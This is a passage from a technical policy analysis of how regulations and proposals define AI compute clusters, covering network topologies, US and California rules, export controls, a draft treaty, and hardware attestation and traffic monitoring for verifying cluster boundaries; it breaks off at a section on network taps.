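Fire-Flyer also shows that two halves of a cluster can train a model together with little network capacity between them. DeepSeek divided the network into two zones, each with about 600 hosts and nearly 5,000 GPUs, and connected them with only a few direct links. The scheduler let at most one job span both zones and arranged its communication so that only one pair of hosts exchanged data across the boundary. The gradients of a 13-billion-parameter model take up 26 GB at two bytes each, which a 200 Gb/s card can send in about one second. One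 card on each side was therefore enough to connect the zones for a model of that size.

On Fire-Flyer, training and storage traffic shared the same card and cable, and only settings in the InfiniBand network separated them. An and colleagues assigned each kind of traffic to its own queue in the switches and gave each queue a share of the capacity. A rule that exempted storage networks would be impossible to apply here, because DeepSeek could have truthfully described its entire training network as a storage network.

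Other operators have built similar systems. The Swiss supercomputer Alps, where researchers trained the open language model described in *Apertus* (2025), has 10,752 GPUs, each with 200 Gb/s of network bandwidth. All its resources connect to one high-speed network, so storage probably shares that network with training. In Amazon's cloud, the Elastic Fabric Adapter, which customers use for large training jobs, can provide both ordinary networking and a faster path for training on the same network card.

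DeepSeek later separated its training and storage networks. Each host in its newer cluster has eight network cards for training and a ninth, with 400 Gb/s of RoCE Ethernet, for storage, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. The ratio of back-end to storage bandwidth is eight to one, as in NVIDIA's current designs. Separation seems to be the norm for large new clusters, but a rule would also have to cover older and cheaper ones.

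### Shared storage as an indirect path

Accelerators can exchange data through shared storage without a direct connection. One group can write its model state to a file, and another can read it. Every host in a data center usually has access to shared storage, and most reading and writing of model state there is ordinary checkpointing.

On Fire-Flyer, jobs typically saved a checkpoint every five minutes, so they lost at most five minutes of work when hardware failed. Each host could write more than 10 GB/s, and saving or loading a checkpoint took a few seconds. The scheduler also interrupted jobs to make room for others and resumed them later from their checkpoints. One group of accelerators could therefore stop, and another could continue its work from the same checkpoint. This handoff is not synchronization, because only one group trains the model at a time. An inference service that loads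 a finished model is not synchronizing either, since it sends no updates back.

Sharing files becomes synchronization when two groups train at the same time and each repeatedly merges the other's updates into its own copy of the model. They are then effectively doing data parallelism through files, with the same effect on the model as if the updates had traveled over a direct link.

NVIDIA's storage system would be fast enough to carry training updates. Suppose the two halves of the sixteen-unit design train a trillion-parameter model and exchange updates only through storage. Each half writes 2 TB and reads the other half's 2 TB. At the storage speeds given earlier, the writes take 1.25 seconds in total and the reads take about 0.6. Exchanging updates at every ten-second step would make training 19% slower. With low-communication training that synchronizes every 100 steps, the slowdown would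 fall to about 0.2%. These figures assume nominal speeds, and real file systems add delays, but the margin for synchronizing every 100 steps is very large.

Reading patterns help tell ordinary checkpointing from an exchange of training updates. Jobs write ordinary checkpoints often but read them rarely, mostly after a failure or an interruption, so two running jobs that regularly read each other's files are probably training one model. Write frequency doesn't distinguish the two cases, since Fire-Flyer's jobs saved checkpoints every 300 seconds, while the two halves in this example would exchange updates only every 1,000 seconds.

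Reinforcement learning falls between the two. The accelerators that generate answers are part of the training run, but they may load new parameters from storage every few minutes without sending any updates back. A rule that defined synchronization as a two-way exchange of model updates would miss this arrangement, while one that counted every repeated loading of parameters would also cover companies that frequently update the models they serve.

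Storage servers can also connect networks that look separate on a diagram. Fire-Flyer had about 180 storage servers, each with one 200 Gb/s card in each zone. Together they had about 36 Tb/s of network capacity to each zone, 180 times the capacity of the single pair of hosts that carried gradients between zones. An inspector who traced only the links between switches would have missed this connection, the largest between the two zones.

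### Should a rule count them?

The main reason to leave these networks out is that they connect everything. NVIDIA describes the front-end as the primary network for connecting all parts of the data center. If a front-end link were enough to count two accelerators as one cluster, the eight GPUs a small company rents in a cloud region would be in the same cluster as every other customer's GPUs there. The reported size would measure the cloud provider's property and be a poor guide to anyone's ability to train a large model.

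Leaving these networks out completely is hard to justify, though, because the operator in the earlier example could divide its back-end in two, report two clusters of half the size, and lose less than 1% of its training speed. Exempting them would also encourage operators to move capacity from the back-end to the front-end. The GB200 rack already had half as much bandwidth on the front-end as on the back-end.

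No single threshold on bandwidth per accelerator separates training networks from front-end networks. A Vera Rubin GPU has 200 Gb/s of front-end bandwidth, the same as a GPU on Alps has for training. Fire-Flyer trained with 25 Gb/s per GPU. A threshold low enough to include Fire-Flyer would also include every current NVIDIA front-end, and one high enough to exclude those front-ends would also exclude Fire-Flyer and Alps.

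A limit on the capacity between groups of accelerators works better, because it would not restrict how fast a host can reach storage or users. Ordinary front-end work needs little traffic between groups, since hosts mostly communicate with storage servers, management systems and the outside world. At 1 Tb/s between the two halves of NVIDIA's design, the 2 TB exchange would take 16 seconds and lengthen a ten-second step to 26 seconds. One half could process the same batch alone in 20 seconds, so joining them for synchronous training would no longer be worthwhile. The 1 Tb/s limit is about 1/300 of the capacity the design installs.

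But the right limit depends on the model. A model with 100 billion parameters would need only 1.6 seconds for the exchange at 1 Tb/s, and low-communication training could work with far less capacity. The limit would also have to cover shared storage, or the two halves could exchange their updates through files.

The burden would vary by operator. A cloud provider already separates its customers' traffic and could limit what passes between them, although some inference systems that move data between racks would need an exception. A company that uses a whole building for its own models has less reason to divide the front-end and could report the building as one cluster. It would have to prove that the front-end and storage paths are limited only if it wanted the building to count as several clusters.

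## What have laws and proposals counted as a cluster?

Since 2022, US regulators, California's legislature and several research groups have each had to decide which links join accelerators into one unit. Their bandwidth limits range from 25 to 2,400 Gb/s, but the numbers aren't comparable, because they variously apply to a network connection, a single chip, or all the links between separate hosts.

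### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The Commerce Department was to set the technical conditions. Until it did, the order's text in the Federal Register (2023) applied the duty to any computing cluster that met three conditions:

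- It had "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- The machines were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (Gbit/s means the same as Gb/s).
- It had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI.

Hosts are "transitively connected" if a chain of qualifying links joins them. If host A has a qualifying link to host B, and B has one to host C, all three belong to one cluster. On a literal reading, an inspector would draw every host, switch and link, erase the links of 100 Gb/s or less, and count each group that was still connected as one cluster.

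This works well for most back-end networks. It also covers DeepSeek's training cluster, because each host is a machine with a network card in all eight of the cluster's network planes, which connect only inside the hosts.

The front-end network is also data center networking in the ordinary sense, and the order doesn't exempt it. Each Vera Rubin tray has two 400 Gb/s front-end ports, so a chain of front-end links would join all such hosts in a data center into one cluster, even if different customers rented them. The same applies to storage traffic, which usually shares those ports. A cloud company could argue that different customers' hosts aren't connected because its software keeps them apart. The order doesn't settle whether a connection means a physical path or a path that the current settings allow.

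Scale-up links are no clearer, because the order leaves "machine" undefined and an operator could present a whole domain as one machine.

The co-location condition excludes inter-site links, but applying it depends on what counts as a "single datacenter". Meta's Prometheus connects several buildings through a shared layer of switches, and Meta could reasonably call them one data center or several. Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are clearly two data centers. The condition matters little for sites of that size, since each would probably exceed the computing threshold alone and Microsoft would report both.

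It matters more for sites just below the threshold. At NVIDIA's stated speed for four-bit training, 36 Vera Rubin racks can perform about 9.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. An operator with 36 racks at each of two sites would have nothing to report under the order, even if the sites trained one model together over a 100 Tb/s link.

The order used the same definition when it directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report certain training runs by foreign customers. As an interim test, a run qualified if the model needed more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the customer trained it on a cluster of this kind. A customer who split a run between two data centers could have argued that no single cluster had trained the model, even if both sites were far above the threshold.

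### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies to notify BIS every quarter of large training runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

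The proposal raised the networking figure in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 Gb/s and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center. BIS did not explain either change.

The document also contains two versions of the new definition. The proposed regulation, which would have been the binding text, refers to machines connected by "data center networking", while the request for comments refers only to "networking". With the co-location condition gone, the words "data center" could decide whether inter-site links count. Under the regulation's wording, but not the shorter version, an operator could argue that a fiber line between two cities is telecom networking and not data center networking.

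If inter-site links count, 800 Gb/s channels between sites could make all of a cloud company's data centers count as a single cluster. A report of that cluster's location would then list all of those data centers.

In its proposal, BIS specified how to measure computing power but gave no comparable instructions for bandwidth. The limit of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second applied "without sparsity", which excludes a hardware shortcut that skips zeros and can double a chip's advertised speed. A note added that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. The proposal defined "company" and "model weights" but not "machine" or "data center networking".

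Even the computing limit doesn't specify the precision of the arithmetic. An H100, NVIDIA's leading chip in 2023, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers, so reaching 10<sup>20</sup> took about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit. With 4-bit numbers, 40 Vera Rubin racks, containing 2,880 GPUs in total, are enough.

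### What commenters said, and what became of the proposal

Five organizations whose comments are public wrote at length about the reporting burden or computing power, but none discussed the change to 300 Gb/s.

The trade association CCIA (2024) described the thresholds as those of the executive order, without mentioning that the networking figure had tripled. It asked for consistent guidance on measuring computing power and pointed to principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. SIIA's *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) made the same request for software and information companies. Neither association asked how to measure bandwidth. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule to Establish* (2024) opposed computing thresholds altogether and recommended judging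 models by their performance.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce came closest to asking about cluster boundaries in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), where it asked whether a company must keep reporting a cluster that it has already reported. The answer depends on when a cluster stops being the same cluster. If an operator runs a new cable between two halls that it reported separately, it has bought no chips, but under the proposed definition it now has one cluster of twice the size. The proposal covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, but did not make clear whether adding a cable counts as developing one.

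The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, was the only one of the five to endorse a definition. Its submission, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), proposed a national registry of large groups of chips and defined them in the executive order's words, including the single-data-center condition and the 100 Gb/s threshold. Chaudhry's one reservation was about the computing-power threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster that fast needs only 11 days for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so smaller clusters could finish such a run in a few months without being on the registry. Chaudhry suggested that 10<sup>19</sup> might be a better limit, which four Vera Rubin racks would now reach at four-bit precision.

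The proposal never took effect. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, as The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) reported to Congress. BIS does not appear to have published a withdrawal notice, but the rule would have added section 702.7, and the relevant part of the federal regulations in eCFR's *Title 15* still ended at section 702.6 in July 2026.

### A hundred gigabits per second of what?

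Neither federal text states whether its networking figure applies to each port, each accelerator, each host or the total between two groups. The table gives the first three for networks described earlier, in Gb/s each way:

| Network | Per port | Per accelerator | Per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin back-end | 800 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Vera Rubin front-end | 400 | 200 | 800 |
| OpenAI's eight-plane back-end | 100 | 800 | at least 800 |
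| Alps, one shared network | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Fire-Flyer 2, one shared card per host | 200 | 25 | 200 |

"Per port" is probably the most natural reading, because engineers usually describe a network by the speed of its links, but it gives the worst results. OpenAI's network has ports of exactly 100 Gb/s, so it would not count if the threshold were "over 100". Raising the threshold to 300 Gb/s would also exclude Alps and Fire-Flyer, which are training networks, but would still include the Vera Rubin front-end.

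Measuring per host includes OpenAI's network again. But at either figure it also includes the Vera Rubin front-end network, so it counts the machines of a cloud company's different customers as one cluster.

Reading 300 Gb/s as a limit per accelerator would work best for current NVIDIA systems, because it falls between the front-end's 200 Gb/s and the back-end's 1,600 Gb/s. But the texts refer to machines, and few people would call a single GPU a machine. A per-accelerator limit would also exclude Alps and Fire-Flyer, though this would have made no difference in practice because both are well below 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Alps, the faster of the two, reaches about a tenth of that with 16-bit numbers.

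None of these three measures works between large groups. If an operator joins two halls with a single 400 Gb/s link, they count as one cluster under the per-port reading of both texts. Yet exchanging the gradients of a trillion-parameter model over that link would take 40 seconds per step, making joint training slower than using one hall alone. With a thousand 100 Gb/s links, the exchange would take 0.16 seconds, but the halls would not count as one cluster under the same reading because no single link exceeds the limit.

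Measuring the total capacity between the halls would treat both cases more sensibly, but 100 and 300 Gb/s are far too low as limits for synchronous training. A limit at that level would catch some low-communication training, along with many ordinary connections for backups and users.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Its definition of a computing cluster kept the executive order's 100 Gb/s and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second thresholds and the word "transitively". Like the Commerce proposal, it did not require the machines to be in a single data center. It was therefore the broadest of the three US definitions, and read literally, it could have counted most of a cloud company's sites as one cluster.

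Such a broad reading would have done little harm in this bill, because the definition only determined which companies had duties as cluster operators. Those duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator then had to identify the customer and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using. A large cloud company would have had these duties whether its data centers counted as one cluster or twenty.

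The federal reporting rules depended more on where a cluster's boundary was drawn, because companies had to report the computing power of each cluster. A cap on cluster size would depend on it most, because an error could misclassify a legal cluster as too large or allow one that exceeded the cap.

### Limits on the chip instead of the cluster

US export controls have mostly regulated chips instead of defining clusters. The October 2022 rule restricted sales to China of chips that both met a computing performance threshold, which NVIDIA's A100 exceeded, and had a total input and output bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s, excluding connections to the chip's memory. The total counted both directions, so 600 GB/s meant 300 GB/s, or 2,400 Gb/s, each way.

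This limit applied to all data transfer on and off the chip, including NVLink and the PCIe connection to the host's network cards. In practice, it affected only NVLink, because no other connection was nearly as fast. Within weeks, NVIDIA responded with the A800, an A100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, an H100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Both chips kept their full speed for the arithmetic used in AI training, and NVIDIA could sell them in China without a license.

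DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and avoided tensor parallelism, the form of parallelism that depends most on NVLink. Each GPU's 400 Gb/s network card provided 100 GB/s counting both directions, a sixth of the rule's 600 GB/s limit. The rule slowed the links between the eight GPUs in each host but did not affect the network that joined the hosts into a cluster.

BIS dropped the bandwidth condition in October 2023. Since then, the main test has been total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The A800 has the same score, so it became subject to the controls too, as did the H800.

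The 600 GB/s limit would be a poor guide to cluster links today. It once separated fast scale-up links from slower ones, but it would not cover even the fastest scale-out network that NVIDIA now sells. That network gives each Vera Rubin GPU 1,600 Gb/s in each direction, the same as the H800's reduced NVLink, which was below the limit.

In January 2026 the export rules again included a bandwidth limit, this time on memory. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the chip's own memory, and its bandwidth affects how fast the chip can run a model but not how many chips an operator can connect.

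The 2022 export rule did define one kind of whole system, the supercomputer. It had to have at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing power, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). A petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and the volume corresponds to 400 racks. About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit threshold.

Volume is easy to measure, and no one has to decide whether a cable belongs to the front-end or back-end network. But the definition sets no minimum bandwidth, so it could treat a hall of loosely connected servers like a training cluster. It also cannot count two sites as one system. And it measures 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer.

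A more recent US draft would have regulated exports by quantity. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* described a licensing system with tiers based on planned computing capacity, the lowest of which covered shipments of up to 1,000 GB300 GPUs, or about 14 racks. The government withdrew the draft in March 2026, and an official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage. Counting chips at the point of sale avoids the question of which links count, but it doesn't show how the buyer later connects the chips or whether several buyers pool them.

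### A draft treaty with a much lower limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under international monitoring. Chips belong to the same networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

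- They are in the same place.
- The bandwidth between separate hosts adds up to more than 25 Gb/s.
- Their operators have networked them to perform workloads together.

Unlike the US texts, the draft specifies that the bandwidth is a total between hosts. It doesn't mention data center networking, so back-end, front-end, storage and inter-site links all count. The workload condition also covers links that don't exceed the bandwidth limit. For example, two sites that used Streaming DiLoCo over a link of exactly 25 Gb/s would still be one cluster because they work together.

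The definition also covers a lot of equipment that no one uses to train large models. Three ordinary eight-GPU servers in one room would be a covered cluster, even without a cable between them. Five companies that each rented space for four H100s in the same building might together count as one. This breadth fits MIRI's purpose, which is to bring nearly all advanced chips into monitored facilities, but a government that only wanted reports on the largest training clusters would receive many irrelevant ones.

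The example of two sites with 36 Vera Rubin racks each, joined by 100 Tb/s, shows how differently these texts treat the same equipment:

| Text | What it would count |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | no cluster above the threshold |
| Commerce proposal, regulation | one cluster of 5,184 GPUs if the inter-site link is "data center networking", otherwise none |
| Commerce proposal, request for comments | one cluster of 5,184 GPUs |
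| SB 1047 | same as the proposed regulation |
| MIRI's draft treaty | one cluster of 5,184 GPUs; each rack would be covered even alone |

### Building the boundary into the hardware

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues (2024), proposes a "fixed set", in which each chip could exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in a predetermined group. That group would be the cluster. Because the hardware would enforce the boundary, no one would have to infer it from cables, and an operator could not enlarge the cluster by adding switches.

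A fixed set works well for scale-up domains, because the maker already decides which accelerators belong together. It is less practical for back-end networks, where operators regularly replace failed hardware and regroup hosts for new jobs. Someone would need authority to approve replacement chips, and a careless replacement process could be used to enlarge the set.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al., 2025) discusses a bandwidth cap that can change after the chip is sold. An operator with permission to train could receive a higher cap, and a regulator could lower the cap if training methods began to need less communication. That would avoid the main weakness of the 600 GB/s limit, which stayed the same while hardware changed. But a verifier could learn little about a cluster from the cap without knowing its current setting on every chip.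 Whoever controlled the setting could also disrupt a company's business.

The effect of both proposals depends on where the hardware applies the limit. A limit on NVLink alone would repeat the H800 episode, and a limit on back-end cards would leave the front-end network unrestricted. All data leaving an accelerator passes through the chip's own connections, so a limit there could cover every network. But it would also slow storage and user traffic unless the chip could identify traffic going to accelerators outside the group.

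Scher and Thiergart's proposal is closest to a limit on cut bandwidth. They suggest dividing a data center into pods of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and so little bandwidth to the outside that pods can serve users but not train together. For Llama 3.1, they estimate that a cap of 100 MB/s, for example, would be over a thousand times the bandwidth required for inference and less than a thousandth of that required for training. The cap would have to apply to the pod's total traffic over all networks, or the operator could get around it by using the front-end.

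Such a cap would make some ordinary work very slow. Loading a 2 TB, trillion-parameter model into a pod at 100 MB/s would take more than five and a half hours, so operators would need to keep copies inside each pod or get an exception for incoming data. Inference systems that spread one model over several hundred accelerators would not fit in a pod.

A pod limit also exempts training within a single pod, and each generation of chips makes more training possible there. At full theoretical speed, 128 H100s using 16-bit numbers would need about 25 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while 128 Vera Rubin GPUs using four-bit numbers would need less than nine months. A rule that capped the number of chips per pod would have to lower the cap regularly, or limit the pod's computing power instead.

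## What can attestation show about the links in a cluster?

Reporting thresholds, pod limits and fixed sets all depend on knowing which accelerators can reach each other. An operator who wants two halls to count as separate clusters has to support four claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This device is genuine | a signature over the device's firmware, from a key that the maker certified | on sale for many NVIDIA devices |
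| This link exists | matching signed reports from both ends | possible, but current firmware checks don't include it |
| No other link exists | physical inspection, or encryption that makes undeclared links useless | partly available |
| This link carried only so much traffic | a counter, limiter or tap that the operator cannot alter | prototypes and designs |

Attestation alone supports only the claim that a device is genuine. A lower cluster count depends mostly on the claim that no other link exists, which is the hardest claim to support.

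### What devices can sign today

When a device that supports attestation starts, it computes a hash of its firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware. Its signed report contains this hash and a random number from the verifier, which prevents the operator from reusing an old report. NVIDIA runs online services that check these reports, supply the expected hashes and show whether a device's certificate is still valid.

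NVIDIA lists five sources of signed evidence for the switch trays in its NVLink racks. Four sign hashes of firmware, covering the tray's management controller, a programmable chip, the CPU's startup code and the NVLink switch chips. The fifth, a standard security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, signs measurements of the operating system's bootloaders and the startup settings. The company's device attestation guide, NVIDIA (2025), also covers compute trays and ConnectX network cards.

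According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, GPU attestation requires an H100 or later GPU and a confidential virtual machine, whose contents the cloud operator's software cannot read. A rule that relied on this evidence would therefore have to require operators to run their GPUs with confidential virtual machines.

Companies other than NVIDIA can also collect attestation evidence. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* announced a free library that gathers it from two generations of GPUs and from NVLink switches. Intel offers a service that combines evidence from a CPU and a GPU in one signed result. But both send the GPU evidence to NVIDIA for checking, so a foreign government that distrusted NVIDIA would gain little from either.

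Every item in NVIDIA's list for the switch tray is firmware or a startup setting. A genuine switch with approved firmware would pass that check whichever cables the operator had plugged into it. NVIDIA's *User Manual for InfiniBand Switches* likewise covers attestation and the protocol that switches use to discover their neighbors in separate chapters.

Attestation products were designed to let customers check whether a rented machine is safe for secret data. If the machine doesn't return a valid response, the customer doesn't send the data. A regulator can't detect an undeclared switch this way, because the switch never receives a request that it could fail to answer.

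NVIDIA is extending attestation from single devices to whole racks. The abstract of an NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) describes the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches as one trusted system. NVIDIA says confidential computing covers the full Vera Rubin rack. A rack-level report that identified all 72 GPUs could show that they belong to one scale-up domain, but the uncertain links are between racks.

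### Building a map from neighbor reports

No single device has information about the whole cluster. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a host's CPU can detect its own PCI Express and network interfaces but may have no information about the rest of the network. Network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them.

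Operators use management software such as NVIDIA's UFM to gather data from the whole network. O'Gara and colleagues think this software is the easiest source of that data if the operator cooperates. They doubt a regulator could rely on it otherwise, because an operator might be able to tamper with it easily, and because data centers use different layouts and different vendors' tools.

A verifier could instead assemble a map from signed reports:

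1. The verifier sends a new random number to every device that the operator has declared.
2. Each device signs a report with that number, its own identity and a list of all its ports. For each port, the list gives the link speed and the neighbor's identity, or states that the port is unused.
3. The verifier accepts a link only if the devices at both ends report it.
4. The verifier combines the accepted links into one graph and works out which accelerators are transitively connected, and the cut bandwidth between any two groups.

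Device makers would have to extend their attestation to cover links, because a firmware hash doesn't include the current state of the ports. They would also need a better way to identify neighbors, because in ordinary neighbor discovery a device announces its own name and could give a false one. It would be safer if each device had to sign a random number that its neighbor sent over the link itself.

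Even then, the signature would only show that the neighbor is reachable through that port. An undeclared switch partway along the cable could relay the request and reply while connecting a third device to the same link. The map would also show the links only as they were at the time of the check. Google's optical circuit switches can rearrange a pod in milliseconds, so the verifier would have to repeat the check often and without warning.

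The map has to be almost complete to be useful. If NVIDIA's design for 73,728 GPUs uses Vera Rubin racks, the hosts have 147,456 back-end ports. Suppose the operator claims that the cluster's two halves are separate but has left eight 800 Gb/s cables connecting hosts in one half to hosts in the other. The cables would use only 16 ports, about 0.01% of the total, but the halves could exchange the gradients of a trillion-parameter model in 2.5 seconds per step, as in the earlier example of two halls.

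Without signed port reports, inspectors themselves would have to look for these cables. If they checked a random 1% of the ports, they would have a 15% chance of finding at least one of the 16 cable ends. For a 95% chance, they would need to check about 17% of the ports, or 25,000. The hosts also have 36,864 front-end ports, which could hide the same connection.

Signed reports would make most of this work unnecessary. If every declared device ran approved firmware and had to report all its ports, the operator could not hide a cable by leaving it off the list. The remaining risk would come from equipment the verifier doesn't know about, such as an extra network card in a host or a switch spliced into a cable. That equipment sends no report, so the verifier can't tell from the reports whether it exists.

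Only a physical inspection can tell the two apart. Inspectors would compare the equipment in the room with the declared list, seal unused ports and slots, and install cameras or return unannounced. They could concentrate on the hosts, because every path between accelerators in different hosts has to leave one host and enter another. Links between buildings are easier to check, because fiber enters a building at far fewer places than there are ports inside.

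Scher and Thiergart think their bandwidth limits would probably require physical access to the chips, continued monitoring of them, and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the operator's code. That may be acceptable to a company that worries more about exposing its software than about giving outsiders physical access.

### Encrypted links and who holds the keys

Encryption could make undeclared links useless, so inspectors would not have to find them all. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that high-performance chips encrypt all the data they send to other chips. An accelerator without the right key couldn't use the data it received, even over a hidden cable, so whoever issued the keys would decide which accelerators could train together.

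The keys would have to define closed groups, with each accelerator belonging to exactly one group and rejecting data from any other. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a cap on how many other chips each chip may communicate with, but that cap alone would not limit the size of a cluster. In a ring all-reduce, each accelerator communicates with only two neighbors, so a million accelerators could form one ring under a cap of two.

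The necessary hardware has improved since the 2024 workshop behind O'Gara and colleagues' report. They noted that the H100 could encrypt PCI Express traffic but NVLink would probably need additional encryption hardware. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across its GPUs and CPUs, as well as the whole NVLink fabric. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* adds that NVIDIA's networking software can encrypt traffic between racks at up to 800 Gb/s, and that eleven cloud providers, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

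NVIDIA sells this encryption to protect customers' data and models. It could limit clusters only if someone other than the operator had to approve each rack added to a group. Approvals would have to be quick, because in Meta's test with 98,000 GPUs, something failed about every 18 minutes. If every failure required a replacement device, the cluster would need about 80 new approvals a day. For chips that lack the hardware to encrypt everything, O'Gara and colleagues suggest occasional random identity checks between chips, which they expect to be less secure.

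The operator could get around the encryption by compromising the least secure devices in each group. O'Gara and colleagues describe an attack in which a few compromised devices pass averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Hierarchical reduction makes this attack practical, because each side needs to send only one set of sums. One compromised eight-GPU Rubin host on each side, with 6,400 Gb/s of back-end bandwidth, could exchange the 2 TB for a trillion-parameter model in 2.5 seconds.

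The bridge might not need a compromised accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues warn that data could leave an accelerator over PCI Express and reach another one through the host's CPU. Host software that can read the data can also send it out through a front-end card under a different key. As a deterrent, they suggest adding delay to the PCI Express connection, which would hurt tensor parallelism but hardly affect data parallelism. Unless the encryption extends to the host's CPU and its software, the key authority controls only some of the paths.

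### A prototype that measures and limits traffic

If some links have to stay in place, the operator can try to show that they carry too little traffic for training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small system for doing this in July 2026. They used two hosts in Microsoft's cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by one ordinary 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A program on each host read the traffic counters and sent them to a central database, which raised an alarm when traffic exceeded a threshold.

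The training workloads used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion, both with ZeRO-3. The inference workloads used models that produced text, images and video.

| Workload | Traffic between the hosts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Training with DiLoCo | none most of the time, with peaks of 150–200 MB/s |
| Generating images | peaks of about 0.7 MB/s |
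| Generating text | about 0.01 MB/s |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s, which is 2,000 to 3,000 times lower than the training traffic they measured. Loading a model before inference exceeds the limit, so they suggest either allowing rare bursts or having a server that the verifier trusts check each model before passing it on.

The prototype also detected low-communication training, in which the hosts synchronized only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges came in large bursts that were easy to distinguish from inference traffic.

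An operator could avoid those bursts by spreading each exchange over time, as Streaming DiLoCo does. A hard limit would still slow the training. Sending 100 GB at 1 MB/s takes about 28 hours, while the ordinary run, judging by its traffic, took roughly an hour and a half. Compressing the updates by a further factor of 20 would remove most of that delay, and Scher and Thiergart consider a factor of 100 plausible.

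The limit has more margin for larger models. For a trillion-parameter model, a hundredfold compression still leaves 20 GB per exchange. If the 1 MB/s limit applied to the whole group of accelerators holding one copy of the model, each exchange would take 5.6 hours, four times as long as 500 steps of ten seconds each. The test therefore shows that a simple monitor detects a simple attempt at evasion, but it is weaker evidence about an operator who designs the training run around the limit.

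The prototype's monitoring software runs on the operator's own hosts, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially spoofable. It takes a sample every 15 seconds, and the 100 Gb/s link can carry 2 GB in 0.16 seconds, so a burst between samples can escape an alarm based on the momentary rate. They therefore added an alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour, which is much harder to evade. However, image generation would also trigger this alarm if it continued at its peak rate for a full hour.

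The monitor covered only each host's main Ethernet card and its PCI Express traffic, and left out management networks and any other cards. Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that a real system would have to attest both that the monitor covers every link between hosts and that nobody has altered its figures. Current device attestation could help show that the figures are unaltered, because it can show that approved monitoring firmware is running. It does little to show that the monitor covers every link, so checking that again requires an inspection.

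The limiter would be harder to tamper with if it ran outside the host's software. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the company Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that uses data processing units (DPUs), network cards with their own processors, to limit each tray's bandwidth. The BlueField front-end card in each Vera Rubin tray is a DPU, and an operator could prove that it runs approved firmware with the limit built in. But data sent through the tray's back-end cards would bypass the limiter, so the operator would have to disconnect those cards or limit their traffic too.

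Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* places the limit around rack-sized pods instead of single trays and averages the traffic over an interval. Pods suit large models better because inference often needs more accelerators than one tray contains. Averaging allows short bursts, so the length of the interval matters. The goal is to make it extremely inefficient to train a model larger than today's frontier, which is easier than preventing all training.

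### Taps at the edge of a data center

A network tap copies the traffic on a link, for example with a splitter that diverts some of the light from a fiber. It works independently of the operator's hosts, so the operator can't falsify the tap's record by changing the hosts' software.

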